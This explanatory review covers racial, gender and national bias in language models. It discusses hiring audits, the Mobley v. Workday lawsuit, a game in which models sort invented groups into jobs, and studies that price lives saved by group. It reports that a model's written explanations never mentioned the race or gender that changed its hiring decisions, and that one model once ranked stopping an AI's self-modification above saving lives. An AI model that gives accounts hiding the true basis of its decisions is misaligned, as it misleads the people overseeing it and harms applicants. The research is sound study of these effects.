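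Hiring also involves steps other than accepting or rejecting applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studies résumé summaries, in which a model's wording can vary with the candidate's name and affect a later decision. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements. For advertisements whose wording subtly suggested that some people were unwelcome, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black job seekers, about 6.8 out of 10 for both men and women. An employer that tested its advertisements with such a model would get a prediction of how Black applicants feel about them, which might be wrong.

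### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Match résumés to jobs | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open chat models | Interview, yes or no | Black candidates favoured by up to 12 points in realistic settings |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models | Phone interview, yes or no | White names favoured by 2.1 points in the 2023 model; no significant gap or Black names favoured in the rest |

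The kind of model could explain the difference between these results, but the task also looks important. All three of Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models were built on Mistral-7B, and the model that moved furthest towards Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's main comparison was Mistral Small, from the same company. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the task matters. One of the embedding models, GritLM, can also write answers, so someone could ask it to match résumés and then to make yes-or-no decisions about the same people. None of these audits did this.

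Researchers have done more testing of prompts. Karvonen and Marks showed that context in a prompt can create a gap. They suspected that Meta's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds determined which group the gap favoured, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted those phrases. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt without a culture page or an instruction against discrimination, and most of the newer models still favoured Black names, though by less. The prompt therefore seems to affect the size of the gap more than its direction.

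Gao and colleagues think post-training is the cause. They suggest that models first reproduced the preferences in their training text, that developers then overcorrected, and that more recent methods have brought the models closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the evidence for the first step comes from a single model from 2023. A proper test would run the same audit on a model before and after post-training. Yahia and colleagues made that comparison with stereotyped sentences and found no general reversal.

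A model could both prefer stereotyped sentences and favour Black applicants, because post-training may leave a stereotyped association in place while teaching the model to respond differently when a question appears to be about discrimination. Not every preference has to come from pre-training, since models have also developed preferences among invented groups in a hiring game.

Wilson and Caliskan directly tested only one explanation, the frequency of the names, and it could reverse their result. Gao and colleagues' audit used the same lists of names for every model, so name frequency can't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo's results disagreed with those of the later models, unless the later models had learned to treat rare names differently.

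### Instructions, reasoning and internal edits

Karvonen and Marks show that telling a model not to discriminate can work in a simple test but fail when an employer adds its own text to the prompt. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits need to use the employer's prompt, because an auditor who used only a plain prompt could pass a model that favours one group once the employer adds its own text.

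Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the decision removed the gap in the commercial models when the prompt described Meta. The gap returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (They had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model for that test, because it rejected almost everybody.)

The written reasoning did not help detect the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed when the researchers changed only the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender, and they gave only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting the candidate.

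Reasoning has had a clearer effect on word associations. In Apsel and Jones's *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models matched words such as "career" and "family" with names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 1 meant every match followed the stereotype, and 0 meant no overall bias. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score over fifteen stereotypes fell from 0.59 to 0.18. For OpenAI, the study compared two different models, which scored 0.41 without reasoning and 0.13 with it. Scores for Gemini and Llama barely changed.

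The drop did not occur for neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". If reasoning weakened every learned association, it should have affected these words too. More likely, it gives some models a chance to recognise a stereotype and avoid it. That would help less with a résumé, where nothing draws attention to the applicant's race.

The best results came from editing the models' internal values. Karvonen and Marks averaged these values over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. If $v$ is the list of values at some point in the network, $u$ is the race direction (with length 1) and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit is

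$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u.$$

Suppose the White texts average 3 along this direction and the Black texts average 1. The edit sets every text's value along the direction to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers applied the edit throughout the network and did the same for gender.

Gaps in the four open models usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The directions came from short synthetic texts that stated people's race or implied it with a name, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college. In this experiment, the models' decisions changed when their representation of race was edited, whereas the probes in the X-ray studies could show only that race was readable from a model.

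The edit lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than half a point in two models, 1.1 points in a third and 3.7 points in the smallest. An employer that uses a commercial model only through a website or an app can't make this edit, so the provider would have to. Karvonen and Marks tested only for differences between Black and White candidates and between men and women, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

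### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over automated hiring concerns Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. Chat models favoured Morehouse graduates in Karvonen and Marks's test, but that isn't evidence of how Workday's tools treated Mobley.

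The plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. If both allegations are true, the bias could come from copying past hiring decisions, as with the model trained on police searches, rather than from associations in ordinary text.

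No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone. In July 2024 the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights). In May 2025 it provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group, a step with a low legal bar (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)). In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026)).

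On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people in that group. Workday also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether to turn them on.

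Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the features and from nearly 500 that had turned on none. This supports Workday less than it seems to, because most applications fail whatever software an employer uses. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. A list of rejections can't show whether a feature made rejection more likely for one group. That would require comparing how the software scored similarly qualified people of different races, ages and sexes.

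Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can sue as a group, but she won't yet decide whether the software discriminated.

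## Language models that develop preferences among invented groups

The chat models in the résumé audits could draw on what people have written about Black and White Americans. Psychologists invented the Tufa, the Aima, the Reku and the Weki, so no such text exists about them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models hire people from these four groups. The models soon steered each group towards a different kind of work, although the groups did not differ.

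### The hiring game

The model plays a consultant who fills 40 vacancies for the mayor of a fictional city. One person from each group applies for each vacancy, and the model knows only each applicant's group. It picks one and learns in the next message whether the hire worked out (1 point) or not (0 points). The model is instructed to make as many good hires as possible, but it isn't told that every applicant succeeds with probability 0.9, regardless of group or job.

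The twenty jobs in the game fall into four classes, according to how competent and how warm people expect the workers to be. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, lawyers and bankers on competence only, childcare aides and waiters on warmth only, and janitors and cashiers on neither. Each class accounts for a quarter of the vacancies.

In one possible run, the city first needs a doctor. The model picks a Tufa for no particular reason and gets a point. It gets another for hiring a Weki as a janitor. When the city needs a professor, the model picks a Tufa again because a Tufa did well as a doctor. An Aima fails as a lawyer, so the model gives the next job in that class to a Reku, who succeeds, and it keeps choosing Reku for that class. The Aima end up with the childcare jobs. After 40 rounds, the model has made about 36 good hires but has tried only five of the 16 combinations of group and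 job class, never hiring a Weki as a doctor or a Tufa as a janitor.

A simple formula shows why the untested combinations stay untested. If a player starts out thinking that any success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best estimate after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The estimate for an untested combination is 1/2. One success raises it to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. A player who always picks the group with the highest estimate will repeat an early success. After five successes the estimate is 6/7, and a failure only lowers it to 3/4, which is still above the estimate for untested groups. The estimate for Aima lawyers stays at 1/3, even though the true rate is 0.9 for every combination, because only hiring another Aima lawyer could change it.

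Computer scientists call this a trade-off between *exploiting* what has worked and *exploring* the alternatives. The high success rate discourages exploring. With a success rate of 0.9, a combination's first failure comes on the tenth hire on average, and each job class has about ten vacancies in the whole game.

### How strongly the models sorted people

Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with a *stratification index*. For a single run it is

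$$\text{SI} = \log_2 4 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_g H(p_g), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_g$ lists the shares of group $g$'s hires that fall in each of the four classes. The entropy $H$ is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly and 0 when they are all in one class, so the index runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (one class per group). Suppose each group gets eight of its ten hires in one class and two in another. Then

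$$H = -(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) = 0.72,$$

and the index is 2 − 0.72 = 1.28.

The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt, and compared the results with those of people who had played it in an earlier psychology experiment.

| Who chooses | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
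| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because ten hires rarely fall evenly into four classes. The least stratified result among the leading models was 0.89, about the human level, for Qwen 2.5-72B when it reasoned before answering.

Newer and larger models sorted people more than older and smaller ones from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which was roughly at chance. The models that did best on BBQ, a standard test for stereotyped answers to single questions, tended to do worst here. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that the more capable models again sorted the groups more strongly.

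Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes, where a weaker model might choose more or less at random. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, quotes the published version as calling this a "seemingly rational tendency" that can be "maladaptive". The explanation fits the results, but a low score on the index does not prove that a model is fair. In this setting the index equals the mutual information between group and job class, which is how much knowing a worker's group helps you predict their job class. If a model gave all 40 jobs to the Tufa, knowing a worker's group would not help, and the index would be zero.

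### Whether the models brought the pattern with them

Models might still associate the made-up names with something. If "Weki" happened to sound like a janitor's name, the models would be using associations learned from text, as they may with real names.

The researchers compared each group's jobs across separate runs, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. The Tufa, one of the invented groups, might be doctors in one run and waiters in the next, depending on which early hires succeeded. This variation is good evidence that most of the sorting arose from feedback during the run.

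This evidence is weaker for the models that sorted people most. If a model put each group into a single class and chose that class at random in each run, two runs would disagree about three quarters of the time, giving a distance of about 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to putting each group into a single class when it answered directly, but its distance was only 0.30. The distance for o3 was 0.48. Part of the pattern seems to have recurred from run to run.

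Another check supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues gave most of the models single vacancies with no history and pooled 400 choices per model and prompt. All the indices were below 0.25, and the researchers conclude that the models started with no associations between groups and jobs. But chance produces an index of 0.25 with 40 hires, and would produce only about 0.02 with 400 hires spread evenly over the groups. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.234 and Qwen 0.190 when answering directly, so these two models probably started with a slight leaning, which the feedback could then have turned into a rule. The researchers did not run this check on o3.

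When the applicants were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and the jobs were ones that Americans associate with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them about as strongly as they had sorted invented groups (1.21 to 1.52). The distance between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, which means the models mostly reproduced the same stereotypes each time.

### Attempts to reduce the sorting

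Raising the *temperature*, a setting that gives a model's less likely answers a better chance, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. The fourth, Qwen, fell to 0.91. A higher temperature can have little effect when a model strongly prefers one group. If a model gives the Tufa a 99% probability and splits the rest among the other three groups, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 still leaves the Tufa with about 94%.

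Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually lowered the index a little, often by too little to rule out chance. Changing the story did not help much either. The average index was 1.13 when the model placed refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when it assigned conscripts to army camps.

Lowering everyone's success rate to 0.1 had a larger effect, as expected, because the first choice then fails nine times out of ten and the model tries another. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with reasoning but still scored 1.23 without it. GPT-4o, answering directly, fell below the level of random assignment. When the jobs had more believable success rates, ranging from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's score rose back to 0.82.

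In the refugee version, the researchers also told the model each person's age and education. Sorting by ethnic group fell by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 when the extra details were hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. With more information about individuals, a model can attribute a success to something other than ethnicity. But it may then start sorting people by age, which the index for ethnic groups would not measure.

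Appeals to fairness worked unevenly. The researchers tried adding "Try to be fair in your decisions", telling the model that it valued equality, and describing the city as one that valued diversity. These sometimes lowered the index, but much less than paying for diversity did. In that version, each hire earned an extra

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

points, where $n$ is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired in that sector. The first Tufa in medicine or teaching brings a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third. Ten Tufa in a row would earn 2.9 points in bonuses, while taking turns among the four groups would earn 6.7. Almost every model except Gemini then scored below random assignment, because deliberate turn-taking spreads people more evenly than chance does.

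The models spread jobs evenly when the objective rewarded it. In real hiring, though, an employer who used the bonus would be choosing people by group, which is disparate treatment. The bonus also lowers the number of good hires when groups differ in what they are good at, as Wu and colleagues confirmed in a version of the game with such differences. An employer rarely knows in advance whether the groups differ.

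### Whether anyone is harmed

With equal success rates, any sequence of choices gives 36 good hires on average, so the model loses nothing by repeating its choices. A mayor who counted only good hires would have no reason to complain, and a reader could fairly ask why this should be called bias.

One answer is that the jobs are not equally good. Under random hiring, a Weki who applies to be a doctor has a one-in-four chance. In the imagined run she has no chance, however able she is, because a Tufa happened to do well in the first round. The Weki get all the janitors' jobs in return, but that does little for her. The model rejects her because of her group, without even a sound statistical reason.

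Unequal treatment might even out across groups if thousands of employers each used a copy of the model with its own separate history, since some copies would come to favor the Weki as doctors. A Weki doctor whom one hospital rejected could then apply to another. This would help less if the copies pooled their records of who succeeded, or if they all started with the same slight preference, as Claude Sonnet 4 may have done.

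Repetition also does harm when the groups differ. In another test, each group was best at one class of job, with a success rate of 0.9, and had rates of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 in the others. Always choosing the best group would give 36 good hires in 40, and choosing at random would give 33. After the game, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a given job. The models were right 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, compared with 25% for guessing.

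Wu and colleagues attribute the models' poor results to a failure to explore. That is partly fair, but the task is also hard. A recruiter who used the 80 rounds to try every combination five times, and then named the group with the most successes, would be right only about 39% of the time. The models did clearly worse and learned nothing useful about the groups, even though they sorted people by group throughout.

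This result is a problem for the indifference claim, because the models relied heavily on group membership in the original game even though it did not help predict success. Defenders of the claim can correctly reply that the models' own records seemed to favour the Tufa as doctors, and that a regression on complete records would have found no difference. But the models' records were incomplete because of whom the models had chosen to hire.

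### Seeing outcomes only for those selected

The imaginary college's regression learned from records that its own predictions had not influenced. But in many real settings, a system's decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded next. Wu and colleagues compare their result to predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues study in *Runaway feedback loops in predictive policing* (2018).

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol finds a crime on three days in ten wherever it goes. Each day the police send their one patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. If the first find is in the north, the patrol never goes south again. After another 100 days, the records show about 30 more crimes in the north and still none in the south. In the hiring game, a failure can make the model try someone else, but here a day without a find doesn't lower the north's total.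 Dividing finds by patrols would give the right rate for the north, but the south would have no rate to calculate until a patrol went there.

Being selected by the police is a burden, so the harm falls on people in the heavily patrolled district, whereas in hiring and lending it falls on the people who are not selected. The records don't show how those people would have done if they had been hired or given a loan.

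A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to. Suppose a bank reviews its loans after a year and stops lending to any group that repaid less than 92% of them. It has made 500 loans to a majority group and 20 to a minority, and members of both groups have a 95% chance of repaying. The chance that the majority's repayment rate falls below 92% is around one in a thousand. Two defaults are enough to put the minority below 92%, and the chance of at least two is 26%. Once the bank stops lending to the minority, it gets no new repayment data that could correct the mistake. If it had overrated a group instead, it would have kept lending and discovered the mistake from the defaults.

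When a system gets outcome data only for the people it accepts, it corrects chance errors in a group's favour but tends to keep errors against the group. The errors therefore don't even out as they do in an ordinary regression, and the system can exclude a small group indefinitely, even with perfectly accurate labels and no motive to discriminate.

Language models that screen résumés today mostly don't learn this way, because an employer needs months to find out whether a hire worked out and may never give the model that information. The feedback loop requires a system that keeps a record of its decisions and receives their outcomes. An expert cited by Tech Brew expects models with better memory to rely too much on past behaviour.

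A slower feedback loop can involve the people who use the models. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) describe hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. They argue that such decisions end up in the text and feedback that train the next model, so bias grows with each generation. The experiments showed the copying, but the growth is an inference, and the résumé audit of 14 models found no steady increase. They also cite the invented groups as evidence that cleaner training data will not be enough. This claim is better supported, because there was no training text about the Tufa to clean.

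Collecting outcomes from some cases the system did not select does break the loop. Amsterdam's plan to investigate randomly selected welfare cases would do this. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants just below its cutoff and record who repays. It would lose money on some of these loans and would have to keep making them long enough to learn about its smallest groups.

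## Language models asked to choose whose lives to save

Researchers have also asked language models which of two groups of people they would rather see saved from a fatal illness. In the hiring game, a model could find out whether each hire worked out, but this question has no recorded outcome and no score to improve, so the indifference claim can't be used to predict the answer. Many models' answers still vary consistently with people's nationality, religion, race or sex. On one reading of the answers, one Japanese life counts for as much as ten American lives. Critics mostly accept that the pattern exists but dispute what it means.

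### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models which of two briefly described states of the world they would prefer. One option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims are. The model had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each model most questions ten times and tried both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

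They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To compare $x$ with another outcome $y$, the method divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then turns $d$ into the probability that the model prefers $x$. If $d$ is 0, the probability is 50%, and if $d$ is 1, it is 84%. Such numbers fitted the answers of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1% of the time.

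To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved. For each group $X$ they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Since $\ln 1$ is 0, $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person from the group. The slope $a_X$ controls how fast utility rises with the number saved. Going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

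The *exchange rate* is the number of lives in one group that the model's choices treat as equal to one life in another. It comes from setting two curves equal. Suppose the curves for two invented countries are

$$U_{\text{Arland}}(N) = 0.5 \ln N + 1.15, \qquad U_{\text{Borland}}(N) = 0.5 \ln N.$$

Saving one person in Arland has a utility of 1.15. To reach the same utility in Borland takes

$$0.5 \ln N = 1.15, \qquad N = e^{2.3} \approx 10$$

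people, so the rate is ten to one.

The model's answers are less lopsided than that rate makes them sound. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses to save one Arlander over one Borlander 87% of the time, over five Borlanders 63% of the time, and over ten Borlanders half the time.

The exchange rate also depends on the slope, $a$. If $a$ were 1 for both countries and the gap between them were still 1.15, the rate would be $e^{1.15}$, or about three. A model whose answers barely change with the number of people saved can therefore have a very large exchange rate even when its preference between groups is modest.

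### Nationality, religion, race and sex

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated one life in Japan as worth roughly ten in the United States. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above American lives. It also treated one atheist's life as worth roughly ten Christian lives. They add that asking the model directly may produce a denial of any such preference.

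Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, reran the experiment that October on newer models and with new categories. He reported that most models valued the lives of men, White people and immigration officers less than the lives of others. This is one person's replication with the published method, and it inherits whatever is wrong with that method. Some of his results were:

| Model | Exchange rates implied by its choices |
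|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One Black life equals 8 White lives; one South Asian life equals 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 Black lives equal 100 White lives; one man equals about two thirds of a woman |
| GPT-5 | One non-White life equals 20 White lives; other racial groups nearly equal |
| GPT-5 Mini | One woman equals 4.35 men |
| Grok 4 Fast | Roughly equal by race and by sex |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 closely resembled GPT-5 on race, but the models' choices differed more on immigration. GPT-5 valued most immigrants two to three times as much as native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued one native-born American the same as 6.5 immigrants. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most extreme ratio, valuing one undocumented immigrant the same as about 7,000 officers of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The size of that ratio is not very reliable, because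 it depends on the slope as well as the utility gap. With a slope of 0.5, it takes a gap of 4.4 to produce the ratio, but with a slope of 0.25, a gap of 2.2 is enough.

Arctotherium believed that xAI, which makes Grok, achieved the near-equal result on purpose, because it matches the opinions of the company's owner, Elon Musk. He had no evidence from inside the company, and he asked xAI to publish its method.

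In a later article, Arctotherium points out that politicians, judges and generals use these models. He worries that military analysts might consult GPT-4o without knowing whose lives its answers favour.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, from 2026, also uses forced choices to compare models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The models choose which country's growing influence they would welcome and which country they trust more to be a force for good. They answer similar questions about companies and prominent people. These rankings are newer than the figures above but don't update them, because a model can prefer that Switzerland rather than North Korea gain influence without treating a Swiss life as worth more than a North Korean one.

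### An ambiguity in the question

The original prompt doesn't specify what happens to the group that isn't chosen. A model that picks the Japanese patient is not told that the American patients will then die. A critic writing under a pseudonym reran the GPT-4o experiments with the released code, but changed the options to include who dies as well as who is saved. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die.

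| Value of one life | Original question | With the deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The order of the groups did not change, but the gaps shrank considerably. A Nigerian life was valued at about twelve American lives under the first wording and at two under the second. The critic was not sure that the remaining 1.4-to-1 gap between atheists and Christians was distinguishable from equality.

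The critic interprets the original question as being about which of two pieces of news is better. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, news that someone was cured of it is simply good. In the United States, the same news also means that someone caught malaria there, which could be a sign of an outbreak. A person could therefore reasonably prefer the Nigerian news while valuing both lives equally.

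Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately asked about the states of the world that such news implies, but conceded that the paper should have been clearer about whether one option excludes the other. Mazeika argued that stating the deaths describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not be the same, and that the malaria example does not apply because people die of terminal illnesses everywhere. Adding "who would otherwise die" to the original question had also made little difference to the utilities.

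Mazeika agreed, however, that a model has no single utility function. Mazeika said, without giving figures, that letting the model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared its answers without and with reasoning to a person's quick and considered judgements.

The point about terminal illness is a fair answer to the malaria example, but not to the table. The claim that a model values American lives at a sixth of Japanese lives is about the lives themselves, so that value should still hold when a sentence spells out who dies. If the rates instead measure how welcome a piece of news is, they may be accurate, but calling them "the value of a life" is misleading.

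Arctotherium's own results also suggest that the rates depend on wording. Of all his immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second lowest, though the two phrases describe largely the same people. Defenders of these immigrants prefer the first term and opponents commonly use the second, so the model's choices seem to follow the tone of the description at least as much as the people described.

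### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed long software logs before the question. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations, but all of the variations kept the model's task the same.

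In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices while working on different tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog) and with no task at all. The models chose among 50 outcomes, which included averting one death, or adding a year of life, in each of seven regions of the world. The other outcomes concerned money, animals, world events and AI itself. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing, and cast 122,500 votes in total.

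Models ranked the full set of 50 outcomes in much the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. This is unsurprising, since models generally rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. Within the human-life category, the order was often much less stable. Between the two contexts whose rankings differed most, the correlation was 0.42 for Qwen3 and 0.59 for Llama 3.3, though it was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's choices did shift when human lives were compared with another kind of outcome. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

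Trhlik and colleagues also computed an exchange rate for every pair of outcomes in every context. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure covers all 50 outcomes, not just comparisons between lives in different regions. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. They also define the rate differently, as a ratio of two utilities measured from a "no change" outcome, $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$, with no curve for numbers of people. Their 2.47 is therefore not directly comparable with the near-fourfold change in the American figure after the critic's rewording. But in both experiments, a rate measured in one setting was a poor guide to the rate in another, and in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment the models had time to reason.

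Their prompt with no task produced more divergent rankings than any other context except Reddit. Mazeika and colleagues had used this kind of prompt as the standard case.

### When the model may decline to choose

Most people would object if asked whether they would rather save one Frenchman or one Nigerian, but the original experiment did not allow that response. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries using two scales. The first had four points, each favouring one country over the other, and produced a ranking. The second added "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair, so all eleven countries had the same score.

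Other models also tend to decline to choose when they can. When the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) could answer that the options were equal or that it depends, between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral.

This is good evidence that forcing a choice can produce a ranking from very weak preferences. When two options differ only in nationality and position on the page, nothing else can determine the answer, so even a slight preference looks strong when it is repeated over many questions.

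Answering "no preference" does not show that GPT-4o has no leaning, since a company would train its model to give that answer and a biased recruiter would give it too. The original method could also register indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no preference between two outcomes tend to give the same letter regardless of the order of the options, which counts as 50–50 after averaging over both orders. GPT-4o's answers about American and Japanese lives did not average to 50–50.

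The lack of a neutral answer also can't explain why a model would save fewer people. A model that only needed a tie-breaker between one Arlander and five Borlanders would pick the five, because that saves more lives. An exchange rate well above one implies that the model often doesn't. This tendency to save fewer people is the most troubling part of the original result, and it also shrank the most when the critic stated who would die.

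### Where the leanings come from

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that these utilities come from pre-training, because large models from different companies have similar utilities and the companies train on overlapping text. Trhlik and colleagues also lean toward this explanation, because the effect of context appeared in models from three countries and with different internal designs. The contrast between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" fits this explanation, since the two phrases appear in different kinds of text.

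Associations in text do not so easily explain the direction of Arctotherium's results, which is similar to what the résumé audits found in newer chat models. One explanation for the audit results was that developers had overcorrected in post-training. Training a model never to demean minorities could unintentionally lead it to side with the minority whenever it has to choose. Similar post-training at different companies would also make their models resemble each other.

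Post-training can change these answers. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. The same technique could presumably teach a model to treat nationalities equally. Similar training may explain Grok 4 Fast's answers, but xAI could also have used different text in pre-training.

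None of these experiments compared a model's exchange rates before and after post-training, so the two accounts remain hard to separate. There is better evidence about how much of the result comes from the method. GPT-4o ranked the groups in the same order after the critic reworded the question, which suggests that it had learned some preference among them. But the rates did not stay as large, so the original wording probably produced most of the ten-to-one figure.

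### Whether the choices predict behaviour

Coherent choices alone can't establish that a model has a value system, though they are part of the reason Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have one. A model that always saved people from the country whose name comes first in the alphabet would never contradict itself, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly.

A model's values should also guide what it does when nobody asks about them. As a first test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, and checked whether each model named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The pseudonymous critic objected that no painting was at risk and that a model can recognise a questionnaire. Mazeika answered that what a language model says is effectively what it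 does. That is true of a chatbot giving advice, but answers about an imaginary fire are still poor evidence of how a model would rank patients on a hospital's waiting list.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured seven recent models' preferences among countries, religions, animals and policies. The fitted utilities predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices for every model and category, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported is easy to reproduce. They then gave each model writing tasks framed as a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from terminal illness, if the model's essay won. Other models judged the essays without knowing which outcome was at stake.

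Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect a difference in effort, because telling a model how important it was to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected the models' work. When the cause was harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause.

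Zhou and Ackerman infer that the measured preferences are not desires, and that alarming preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion seems right for these models and tasks. The second is less secure, because a system without desires can still allocate care unfairly through its choices, which are what the original experiment measured.

According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed or null. A user who asks where to send money could therefore get an answer that reflects the model's ranking of the recipients.

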